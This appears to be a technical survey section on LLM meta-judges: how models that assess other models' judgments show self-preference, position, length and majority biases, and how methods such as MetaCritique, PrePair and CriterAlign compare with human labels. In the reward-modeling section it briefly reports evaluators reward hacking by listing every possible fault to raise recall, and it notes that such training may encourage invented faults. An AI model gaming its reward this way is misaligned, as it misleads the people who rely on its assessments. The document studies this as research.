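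A meta-judge may pick its own family's judgments often because that family's evaluators are better, so the rate alone reveals little about bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines medical answers, addresses this by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from outside judges. The same method would work for meta-judges. If outside meta-judges choose an evaluator's judgments in 55% of pairs and a meta-judge from the evaluator's own family chooses them in 63% of the same pairs, the self-preference is eight percentage points.

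Estimates of self-preference vary a lot. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and unrelated models, and found a self-preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and response model. GPT-5 favored GPT-4's responses by 11 points. GPT-4o-mini favored its own by 10 but disfavored GPT-4's by 7, so a shared company is a poor predictor of which responses a judge favors. The effect was larger for overall quality (5.7 points on average) than for safety (1.7). For translations, *M-GATE* (2026) found that the preference for models from the judge's own company came mostly from the Google judge, and was negligible or not statistically significant for the Anthropic and OpenAI judges.

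One way to correct for a meta-judge's bias toward its own model family is to use a meta-judge from a family that produced neither the judgments nor the response being judged. The response's source matters because a meta-judge that overrates responses from its own family may also prefer lenient judgments of them. But a meta-judge from another family may share the preference, in which case comparing the two meta-judges won't reveal the bias.

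### A stated majority

A prompt can indicate which view most evaluators hold by giving vote counts or by including several judgments that agree. Some deference to the majority is reasonable, since independent evaluators who agree are more likely to be right. Deference becomes a bias when the meta-judge follows a majority that is invented or whose members merely repeat each other.

CALM, a collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues also used, measures how much claims about majority opinion sway a judge. It adds a claim that between 60% and 90% of people prefer the worse response, and counts a change of verdict toward that response as an error. For a meta-judge, the added sentence could be "most evaluators preferred judgment B".

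Who is in the majority may also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more to a consensus of their own group and less to a consensus of another group. Step-by-step reasoning reduced both differences below statistical significance. If this applies to meta-judging, a meta-judge would be especially persuaded by agreement among evaluators from its own family.

The operator can leave out vote counts and show the meta-judge only one judgment for each verdict. The meta-judge then chooses without information about how many evaluators agreed, but the operator can still use the counts afterward.

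### A meta-judge with biased evaluators

*Judging with Many Minds* tested whether a meta-judge filters out the biases of the evaluators it reads. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 compared pairs of responses by scoring both. Three of them also served as meta-judges, each reading a pool of two to four judgments. In "select" mode the meta-judge picked the best judgment, whose verdict became final. In "conclude" mode it wrote its own judgment after reading the pool.

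The researchers then made one of four changes to the comparison of responses:

- They swapped the two responses.
- They padded the second response.
- They added a claim that most people preferred one response.
- They asked the models to reason through the task before judging.

Evaluators and meta-judges all saw the changed prompt. The consistency rate is the share of pairs whose final verdict stayed the same. The experiment used 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 439 from CALM. The researchers shuffled the judgments in the pool to limit the meta-judge's own position bias, so the results don't show whether it favors the first judgment or the longest one.

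Averaged over the three meta-judges and both datasets, the consistency rates were:

| Who gives the final verdict | Order swapped | Response padded | Majority stated | Reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same models as single judges | 80.9% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 85.3% |
| Select, two judgments | 79.7% | 72.8% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Select, four judgments | 82.5% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| Conclude, two judgments | 79.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 82.9% |
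| Conclude, four judgments | 83.5% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Adding a meta-judge made little difference, lowering consistency by 1.4 points on average across all pool sizes. The introduction describes a larger reduction in bias in "conclude" mode, but the paper's statistical test found no significant difference between the modes (0.4 points).

With two pooled judgments, consistency was significantly lower than with a single judge, and with three or four it was about the same. The only significant improvement was in "conclude" mode with four judgments, where consistency after an order swap rose by 2.7 points. That result only just reached significance and was one of 24 such tests, so it could easily be chance. In debate, where a critic challenged a judge, consistency fell by about eight points after the first round and did not recover.

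The researchers also added a debiased model to the pool by applying PINE to the older model Qwen1.5-32B. PINE changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the responses can't affect its judgment. With PINE as a fifth member, average consistency after an order swap rose from 82.5% to 83.3% in "select" mode and fell from 83.5% to 82.9% in "conclude" mode. The meta-judges selected PINE's judgments less often than chance.

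The researchers suspect that meta-judges prefer compelling explanations, which an older model may be worse at writing. A meta-judge that sees the pair of responses in only one order also can't distinguish a judgment that favors the first response on merit from one that favors it because of its position. PINE helped more as a critic in debates, where position consistency stayed close to that of a single judge instead of falling sharply.

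### Errors that survive an order swap

Suppose another evaluator gives the 650-gram answer from the rice example 5 out of 5 because "300 × 2.5 is 650". A meta-judge that makes the same arithmetic mistake will prefer this judgment to judgment A, which gives the correct product. It will do so whichever judgment comes first, so its verdict will look reliable when the order is swapped.

In a simple model, a meta-judge's preference for judgment P over judgment Q has three parts: the real difference in quality (q), the effect of an error the meta-judge shares with P's author (e), and the advantage of coming first (b).

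- P comes first: q + e + b
- P comes second: q + e − b
- Average: q + e

Swapping the order cancels b but leaves e untouched.

Shared errors also make agreement between an evaluator and a meta-judge less informative. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they are right on 94% of the items where they agree. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine judges, both are right on 70% and both are wrong on 10%, so they are right on only 87% of the items where they agree, not much better than the evaluator's 80% alone.

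Studies of many models suggest that such correlations are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem.

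Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, which lost credit wherever the judge was wrong and they were right.

Models that compare responses also tend to make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when one of the five best judges in PRIMEAPE was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and it contradicted the human label. Each label came from one annotator and was later reviewed, so some of these cases may be mistakes in the labels. Models of the same family agreed about as often as models of different families, except for a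 pair of closely related Llama models.

Difficult items explain only part of the overlap. Kohli's panels were less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty accounted for 13% to 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists other possible causes, including similar training and overly literal reading of the rubric, but its data can't separate them. The best protection is still information from outside the models, such as a reference answer.

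### Counting changed verdicts

Users of a meta-judge can test it for most of these biases without human labels. They can first collect perhaps 200 pairs of judgments like those it will compare in practice, and record its choices. They can then send the same prompts again unchanged to measure the share of verdicts that change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this share from the share that changes after an alteration to the prompt, and call the difference the excess.

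The tester then makes one alteration at a time:

- **Order:** Swap the two judgments.
- **Length:** Pad the losing judgment without adding a new point. Judgment B, which complained about missing cooking advice, could continue, "Rinsing and cooking are important steps, and leaving out important steps makes a response less complete."
- **Score:** Raise the losing judgment's score by one point and leave its reasons unchanged.
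- **Majority:** Add a sentence saying that most evaluators preferred the losing judgment.

Padding the winning judgment as well would show whether the meta-judge penalizes length instead of rewarding it. The score test is harder to interpret because changing a score can make a judgment better or worse. Judgments A and B both correctly gave the rice answer 2 out of 5, so raising B's score to 3 makes B less accurate, and the meta-judge is clearly wrong if it then switches from A to B. When the right score is unknown, the tester can raise the losing judgment's score in one copy and lower it in another, then compare how often each copy wins.

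The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Alteration | Changed verdicts out of 200 | Share | Excess | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 8 | 4% | – | – |
| Order swapped | 46 | 23% | 19 points | 12 to 26 |
| Losing judgment padded | 34 | 17% | 13 points | 7 to 19 |
| Losing judgment's score raised | 62 | 31% | 27 points | 20 to 34 |
| Majority stated for losing judgment | 20 | 10% | 6 points | 1 to 11 |

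Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the lower end of its interval is above five points. By that rule, this meta-judge is biased by order, length and score, while the evidence on stated majorities is inconclusive. The first step would be to hide the scores and then repeat the whole test, since changing the prompt can affect the other biases too.

If human labels exist for some pairs, the tester can follow *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and count only the verdicts that were correct before the alteration. This separates bias from ordinary mistakes, since a changed verdict may be an improvement when the meta-judge was already wrong.

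All of these tests can miss an error that the meta-judge shares with an evaluator, because the meta-judge gives the same wrong verdict every time. To find such errors, the tester has to include pairs with a known answer, such as one judgment that accepts 650 grams and another that corrects it to 750.

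## Pairwise comparison against scoring and claim checking

A meta-judge can score each judgment alone, or split each judgment into separate claims and check them one by one. Both methods avoid position bias because the meta-judge reads one judgment at a time and can't favor whichever comes first. However, they have other weaknesses.

In the rice example, judgment A identified the multiplication error and judgment B criticized the lack of cooking advice. A meta-judge that compares them picks A as the better judgment. A meta-judge that scores them separately might give A 6 out of 7 and B 3. Claim checking splits A into three claims (the scaling factor is correct, 300 × 2.5 is 750, and the user would buy too little rice) and finds all three true.

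A pairwise comparison produces a winner even when both judgments are bad. With scores, an operator can reject both. The panel of Li and colleagues, for example, discards every judgment that scores 4.5 or less. But whole-number scores often tie, and a comparison might still separate the tied judgments. Claim checking shows exactly where a judgment went wrong, but the checker needs something to check the claims against. Silva and colleagues find no single standard among the methods in use.

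### Wang and Yu's direct comparison

In *Can We Employ LLM to Meta-Evaluate LLM-Based Evaluators?*, Wang and Yu (2025) tested pairwise choice against individual scoring in meta-evaluation itself, so we don't have to infer their result from ordinary judging. They built four frameworks in which language models do the meta-evaluation, to take evaluators' explanations into account without the cost of human annotation. JDEval and MDEval compare evaluations in pairs, while JDEval-i and BSMEval score them individually.

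They concluded that pairwise comparison suits meta-evaluation better. Both pairwise frameworks agreed closely with human annotations, and MDEval matched them 81.7% of the time.

The abstract of their paper doesn't explain the frameworks' names, identify the models or give the number of comparisons, all of which matter for interpreting the 81.7%. It also gives no agreement rate for the two scoring frameworks, so it doesn't show how large the advantage of pairwise comparison was.

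The treatment of ties could explain part of such an advantage. Suppose human annotators always choose the better of two evaluations. A scoring framework gives both the same score in 20% of pairs and ranks them correctly in 85% of the rest. It then matches the annotators on 68% of all pairs, or 78% if each tie counts as half a match. A pairwise framework that matches them on 81.7% of all pairs looks better either way, even though the scoring framework matches them on 85% of the pairs it doesn't tie.

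### How MetaCritique checks claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, built a claim-checking system called MetaCritique. It relied on GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, but the procedure would work with any capable model:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the response.
2. It splits both the reference critique and the critique under test into atomic claims, each of which conveys a single piece of information.
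3. It checks each claim in the critique under test against the question, the response and the reference answer. The share of true claims is the critique's precision.
4. It checks whether the critique under test states or implies each claim in the reference critique. The share that it covers is its recall.

Precision corresponds roughly to soundness, and recall to coverage. MetaCritique combines them into an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

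F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sun and colleagues illustrate claim checking with an example in which a model has to decide whether Kevin or Nick is an injured athlete in bed, given that Kevin is far more physically versatile. The right answer is Nick, but the model chose Kevin. Vicuna-33B, a small model, then wrote a critique that called this response correct and only asked for a clearer justification. GPT-4 split the critique into seven claims and judged five of them true. It also found that the critique covered two of the five claims in the reference critique.

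- precision = 5/7 = 0.71
- recall = 2/5 = 0.40
- F1 = 2 × (5/7) × (2/5) / (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 = 0.51

(The paper prints 10/39, apparently because someone left out the factor of two.)

A score of 0.51 seems high for a critique that called a wrong answer correct. It isn't far below 0.58, the average for model-written critiques when people checked the claims. MetaCritique gives every claim the same weight, so this error lowers the score no more than a false remark about the wording would. A meta-judge that compares whole critiques can prefer the other critique because of the wrong verdict alone.

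Equal weights also reward padding. If Vicuna had added five true but trivial remarks, the critique's precision would have risen to 10/12 and its F1 to 0.54. This would happen even if GPT-4 checked every claim perfectly.

Some claims are hard to call true or false. One claim in Judgment B is that the rice response should have explained how to rinse and cook the rice, but whether it should have depends on what the user wanted. Under MetaCritique's instructions, a claim is true only if it is a factual statement, appears in the material, or follows from the material. Advice fits this definition poorly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with recall on creative tasks. A poem can have many good critiques, and a reference critique can't contain all of their points.

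Claim checking also takes many model calls. In Sun and colleagues' data, a model-written critique contained about eight claims and a reference critique about seven. With one call per claim, assessing ten critiques of the same response takes around 164 calls, including those that write the references and split the critiques into claims. Comparing the ten critiques in pairs, in both orders, takes 90 calls, and scoring each one alone takes ten. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of claims, so pairwise comparison needs more calls than claim checking for 18 or more critiques.

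### MetaCritique's results and its gold ranking

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions with flawed responses, taken from the data behind Shepherd, the early critique model. Each response had one critique by a person and two by randomly chosen models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Two postgraduate students labelled every claim, and a third reviewed their work. GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 85% to 89% of claims. Another postgraduate, who labelled a sample of 100, agreed with them about as often. Without a reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy at checking whether claims were true fell by about three points on human-written critiques and six on model-written ones.

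Each critique has a gold F1 score based on the students' labels. The table shows how closely the scores from several methods correlated with this gold score, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | Human-written critiques | Model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores the whole critique from 1 to 7 | 0.508 | 0.390 |
| MetaCritique with open models, F1 | 0.730 | 0.709 |
| MetaCritique with GPT-4, precision only | 0.355 | 0.667 |
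| MetaCritique with GPT-4, recall only | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| MetaCritique with GPT-4, F1 | 0.841 | 0.886 |

Sun and colleagues also used the methods to choose between the two model-written critiques of each response, and counted how often each method chose the one with the higher gold F1. MetaCritique with GPT-4 did best, beating GPT-4's individual scoring by 44%. Even the version with open models beat GPT-4, whether GPT-4 scored the critiques individually or compared them directly.

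However, the gold ranking strongly favors MetaCritique. The gold F1 uses MetaCritique's own formula, reference critiques and lists of claims, and people supply only the true-or-false labels. The correlation of 0.886 therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4's labels match human labels. When GPT-4 scored or compared whole critiques, its results were checked against a ranking based on a formula it wasn't using.

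Mistakes in the references don't count against MetaCritique either. If the reference critique overlooks a serious fault in the response, neither MetaCritique's recall score nor the gold F1 gives credit for mentioning it, so the two still agree. A pairwise meta-judge that notices the fault and prefers the critique that names it may be marked wrong. It would be fairer to ask people which critique is better without showing them any claim counts.

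The choice of formula can also change which critics rank highest. When Sun and colleagues ranked five sources of critiques with MetaCritique, people had the highest precision, at 83%. But their F1 of 64% put them fourth, behind the open model Auto-J (71%), GPT-3.5 (69%) and another open model, UltraCM (68%). People wrote much shorter critiques, of about three claims each, so they covered less of the reference. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false criticism would reasonably rank them first.

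The strongest evidence for MetaCritique comes from a refinement test that doesn't use the gold F1. GPT-4 revised each response twice, following a different critique each time, and then GPT-4 and human raters compared the revisions. The revision that followed the critique with the higher MetaCritique F1 won more often, and choosing critiques by precision or recall alone worked less well. This shows that the F1 score partly reflects how useful a critique is. Other projects have also used this kind of test. The human comparisons are more convincing than GPT-4's, because GPT-4 had also written the references and checked the claims.

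### Scoring against a reference critique

A reference critique can also guide an ordinary score. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method for critiques of responses to tasks that involve images. GPT-4o wrote a reference critique of each response, using the correct or reference answer and a detailed rubric. GPT-4.1 then scored other models' critiques from 0 to 10 by comparing them with the reference critique, which had a fixed score of 8.

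This method lies between individual scoring and pairwise comparison. Each critique gets its own score, but the judge compares every critique of a response with the same reference critique. Fixing the reference's score at 8 should make results more comparable across tasks, since an 8 always means "about as good as the reference", although how good the reference is depends on GPT-4o.

Zeng and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to score higher. No model whose critiques averaged under 1,000 in length (the text gives no unit) scored above 8. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote longer critiques, scored 8.2, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 6.9. Both models were 83% accurate at judging whether a response was correct, so the accuracy of its verdicts doesn't explain the larger model's lower score.

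Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer critiques often contain fuller, step-by-step reasoning, which the judge scores higher. That may be a good reason for a higher score. But three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-32B) averaged more than the reference critique's 8, even though each misjudged the correctness of at least 13% of responses and GPT-4o had the answers when it wrote the reference critiques. Critics that made so many errors seem unlikely to beat those references on average unless the judge gave a lot of weight to detail or style.

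To check whether the choice of models affected the results, Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new reference critiques for a subset of the data. GPT-4.1 then ranked five critics in the same order as before. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the order only by placing o4-mini above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from its own family. Those two critics' scores had been 0.17 points apart. These results make favoritism toward GPT-4o's style less likely, but they don't rule out a preference for length, which all of these judges could share.

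### Rewarding overlap with human critiques

People can write the reference critiques instead. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human critiques to train evaluators that compare two responses, explain their reasoning and pick the better one. Such an evaluator has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can easily pick the correct one for bad reasons.

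The researchers first measured how often evaluators pick the right response but justify it badly, using HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one specialized 7-billion-parameter evaluator. On math problems, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning, since the answer is much harder to guess. In the HelpSteer3 test, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked a critique as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human critique, so a critique that made a different but valid point could count as flawed.

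Wang, Wang and colleagues then tested several ways to judge whether a critique was sound, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. In one method, a meta-judge read the critique and decided directly whether it was correct. In the others, a model extracted points from the evaluator's critique and the human critique and measured their overlap. The table shows how many of the 49 each of three models classified correctly.

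| Model | Direct decision | Recall of all human points | F1 on core points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 46 (94%) | 45 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 (49%) | 40 (82%) | 42 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 (27%) | 37 (76%) | 36 (73%) |

GPT-4o mini's direct decisions were much worse than coin tosses, possibly because it approved nearly every critique and most of the critiques in this small sample were flawed.

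The overlap methods did far better, but they used the human critique, which the meta-judge didn't see. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of splitting critiques into points from the benefit of having a human reference. The overlap methods would also have had an advantage if the researchers consulted the human critiques when labelling the sample. A cleaner test would give the meta-judge the human critique too. The meta-judge also assessed each critique alone, so the result is a reason for caution about unaided meta-judges in general, but it doesn't test pairwise choice.

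The researchers chose the F1 on core points for training and used GPT-5 mini to measure the overlap. An evaluator earned nothing for a wrong verdict, one point for a right verdict, and a bonus if its critique also had an F1 above 0.5. They decided against recall because it tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task better. An evaluator can presumably raise its recall by listing every possible fault.

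Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward without them. MetaRM is a meta-judge that scores critiques individually. They had to keep training it during the evaluator's training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the evaluator's critiques changed.

The 7-billion-parameter evaluator improved on all seven benchmarks of response comparison when the reward included critiques. The average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists. Its critiques also became more pointed, using words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programming solutions by following these critiques, 87.2% of the solutions passed the tests, compared with 82.3% when it followed critiques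 from an evaluator that had learned from verdicts alone.

### Does comparison amplify superficial preferences?

The main objection to pairwise comparison is that it draws attention to the most visible differences between two texts. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) compare it to a job interview in which a fluent candidate beats a more skilled one. They tested the idea on responses, so applying it to judgments is an inference.

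Several models chose the better of two responses, either by comparing them directly or by scoring each one alone. One test set, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains 319 pairs in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. MT-Bench and RewardBench-Chat contain more ordinary pairs. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels.

| Judge | LLMBar: alone | LLMBar: compared | MT-Bench: alone | MT-Bench: compared | RewardBench: alone | RewardBench: compared |
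|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Pairwise comparison did worse than scoring on every row of the adversarial set and better on every row of the ordinary sets. Ties may exaggerate its advantage on MT-Bench, where the judges gave plain scores. On RewardBench-Chat, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, which makes ties much rarer. Comparison still led there by 4 to 12 points.

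Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written before choosing the wrong response, and 64 of them accurately described that response's flaw. In one comparison, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One response described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many applications. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared them directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it analyzed each response separately first, it wrote that the instruction asked for a single example, and chose the vacuum cleaner.

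Jeong and colleagues turned this into a method called PrePair. The judge analyzes each response without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and compares the responses. On the adversarial set, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge wrote similar analyses with both responses in view, the two models reached only 37.6% and 68.7%, so the separation accounts for most of the gain. GPT-4o scored 86.2% with either kind of analysis, barely more than with a plain comparison. On the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench, PrePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about three points.

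Other response-level results favor comparison when the judge compares one quality at a time. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B predict which of two programs people preferred. Many methods for this task generate criteria suited to the request, such as whether a game's controls work, and then score each program separately on each one. CriterAlign instead compares the two programs on each criterion. A final judge reads these verdicts and both programs, then makes an overall choice.

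The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on 3,785 pairs:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score each program on each criterion | 55.0% |
| Compare the programs in a single step, without listed criteria | 60.4% |
| Compare the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Also split tied criteria into narrower ones | 62.2% |
| Also add general guidance drawn from human votes | 63.6% |
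| Also drop verdicts that change with the order | 64.6% |
| Also add guidance for each type of task | 66.3% |

Switching from scores to comparisons on each criterion raised accuracy by 6.8 points, but the same change also introduced the final judge. The scoring method only added up weighted scores, whereas the final judge could look at both programs again, which may explain some of the gain.

Comparing programs on each criterion gained only 1.4 points over the single-step judge. Much of the full method's lead comes from its guidance, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized how the judge's choices differed from people's on a separate part of the dataset. The same kind of guidance raised the single-step judge from 60.4% to 64.4% without any separate criteria. CriterAlign is therefore decent evidence that comparing programs predicts preferences better than scoring them separately, but weaker evidence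 that listing criteria adds much to a comparison.

Pairwise comparison doesn't work well in every study of code. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested models as judges of software-engineering tasks and found that their pairwise comparisons had disappointing accuracy and often changed when the order was reversed. CriterAlign addresses the second problem by dropping verdicts that change with the order, which raised its accuracy by a point.

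### What might reconcile the results

The type of pair probably explains most of the disagreement. In ordinary pairs, the more polished response is usually better, so a preference for polish does little harm. Seeing both responses also helps a judge notice small differences that a five-point scale would hide. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse response is more polished, so the same preference produces errors.

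The strength of the judge also matters. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the disadvantage of comparison on the adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points to two, and its advantage on RewardBench-Chat shrank from 12 points to four. Both gaps may be even smaller with current models, although pairs that are hard for a stronger judge could widen them again.

PrePair and CriterAlign have opposite starting points, but both make the judge examine specific qualities before it gives an overall verdict. This reduces the influence of first impressions on the outcome.

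If two judgments both find the multiplication error in the rice response and one explains it better, they resemble an ordinary pair, and comparing them directly should work well. The pair is closer to an adversarial one if an evaluator invents a fault and describes it in confident, orderly prose. Training that rewards only correct scores may encourage invented faults of this kind.

A sensible design for a meta-judge would therefore combine the methods. The meta-judge first checks the claims in each judgment separately, using a reference answer if one exists. It then reads both judgments with the results of these checks and compares them on soundness, coverage and usefulness, in both orders. In the rice example, the meta-judge would confirm that 300 × 2.5 is 750 and note that the user never asked for cooking advice before seeing which judgment is longer or better organized. PrePair worked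 for responses, but it is an inference that this design would work as well for judgments. The checks add few calls if the meta-judge checks all of a judgment's claims in one call and reuses the result in every pair that includes the judgment. For ten judgments of one response, this adds ten calls to the 90 used for the comparisons.

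## Testing a meta-judge against human judgment

Few researchers have measured how often a meta-judge agrees with people who choose between the same pairs of judgments. Among them, Wang and Yu found 81.7% agreement, and Goyal and colleagues found 88% for pairs of peer reviews. The expert check in ScaleEval instead concerned choices between responses, and the human labels behind MetaCritique concerned single claims. Most of the evidence below comes from judges of responses, essays and other ordinary texts. The arithmetic is the same for meta-judges, but applying the evidence to them is an inference.

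### Agreement, kappa and sample size

An agreement rate of 81.7% is hard to interpret alone, because two sources agree on some pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the people and the meta-judge would agree if each kept their overall mix of verdicts but chose at random. Suppose both prefer evaluator X half the time and evaluator Y the other half. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.817 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.63.

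If people instead prefer X in 80% of pairs and the meta-judge prefers X in 90%, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and kappa falls to (0.817 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.30. This meta-judge agrees with people on only 29% of the pairs where they preferred Y. A program that always answered "X" would agree with people 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

Kappa also depends on how the researcher codes the verdicts. When the judgments are shown in random order, X's judgment comes first about half the time. If there is no position bias, coding the verdicts as "first" and "second" instead of "X" and "Y" brings chance agreement back to 0.5 and kappa back to 0.63. For ranking two evaluators, the lower kappa from the "X" and "Y" coding is more informative, because it shows whether the meta-judge can identify cases where the usual loser did better. Goyal and colleagues' kappa of 0.76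 is exactly what 88% agreement gives with balanced labels.

Small samples make all these figures imprecise. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 81.7% runs from 74% to 89%, a margin of about 7.6 points, and the interval for the balanced kappa runs from 0.48 to 0.79. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 640 pairs, which would cost $3,200 at the $5 that Mikhailov and colleagues paid for each comparison of responses. The interval is wider if many pairs concern the same few responses.

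### Ties and disagreement among people

Like a win rate, an agreement rate depends on whether the researcher drops ties, counts each as half a match or counts them as errors. Forcing people to choose avoids this problem but hides how many pairs were really ties. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can't reveal this number, however many people make them. For example, if 60% of people choose judgment A and 40% choose B, those may be their real preferences. But it may also be that only 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 80% see no difference and toss a coin. A meta-judge that chose B would contradict the preferences of 60% of people in the first case but only 20% in the second.

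People also disagree about pairs that aren't ties, which limits how well any meta-judge can score. If two experts agree on 77% of pairs and make independent errors at the same rate, each is right on about 87% of pairs, because both are right on 75% and both are wrong on nearly 2%. A perfect meta-judge would therefore match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time. A meta-judge that matched 81.7% of them would be right on about 93% of pairs, again assuming independent errors. A good meta-judge can thus match an expert more often than another expert does, so the rate at which two experts agree isn't the upper limit on its score.

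Using the majority verdict of three such experts would raise the ceiling to 95%. However, if the meta-judge shares the experts' mistakes, the calculation overrates it. For example, if both favor confident prose, they will agree on some pairs where both are wrong.

### How errors distort a comparison of evaluators

Random errors make evaluators look more alike than they are. Suppose people would prefer X's judgments in 70% of pairs, and the meta-judge matches people 81.7% of the time regardless of which evaluator is better. X then wins 0.7 × 0.817 of all pairs correctly and another 0.3 × 0.183 by mistake, for a total of 63%. In general:

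observed win rate − 50% = (2 × agreement − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

The multiplier here is 0.634, so X's margin above 50% shrinks from 20 points to about 13, and its Elo lead from 147 points to 90. The order of the evaluators stays the same on average, but detecting a small difference takes about 2.5 times as many comparisons as with a perfect meta-judge.

Biased errors can reverse the order. In the following invented example, X's judgments are better in 530 of 1,000 pairs, but the meta-judge favors Y's style:

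| | Meta-judge chooses X | Meta-judge chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer X (530 pairs) | 380 | 150 |
| People prefer Y (470 pairs) | 33 | 437 |

The meta-judge still agrees with people on 817 of the 1,000 pairs, but X now wins only 413 and seems clearly worse. If all 183 errors had favored Y, they could have made X appear to lose even with a true win rate as high as 68%. An overall agreement rate of 81.7% therefore can't show that an evaluator with a 60% win rate is the better one.

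The remedy is to report agreement separately for each row, which here is 72% when people prefer X and 93% when they prefer Y. Researchers can then use these rates to correct later results. When people prefer Y, the meta-judge wrongly chooses X 7% of the time, so if it chooses X in 41.3% of all comparisons, X's true win rate is (41.3 − 7.0) / (71.7 − 7.0), or 53%. This correction works only if the error rates are the same in the new comparisons, and the rates are uncertain when they come from a small sample.

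### Close pairs and clear pairs

An average over all pairs can also hide where the errors are. For example, a judge comparing five strong systems and five weak ones might always rank the strong ones above the weak ones but order the systems within each group at random. It would get all 25 pairs between the groups right and about half of the 20 pairs within them, for 78% overall, and its ranking would have an average correlation of 0.76 with the true one. But it couldn't tell whether one strong system is better than another.

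Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found a similar problem in real judges of responses. Developers mostly use judges to compare a system with slightly better or worse ones, but the usual tests include systems of very different ability. When the researchers tested judges on pairs of systems that performed similarly, every judge's correlation with human judgments was worryingly low. They also tested judges that compare each system with a single reference model. These judges ranked systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even when the standard test showed a high overall correlation.

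In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) also object to averaging over all pairs but reach a more favorable conclusion about judges. They argue that a judge can do badly on close pairs and still rank texts well. In the Bradley–Terry model, a text that scores 0.1 higher than another should win 52% of the time, so a loss is unsurprising and barely affects the fitted scores. A text that scores 3 higher should win 95% of the time, so a loss is strong evidence of an error. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood (the measure of fit that is maximized when fitting the model) by the size of the gap between the two scores.

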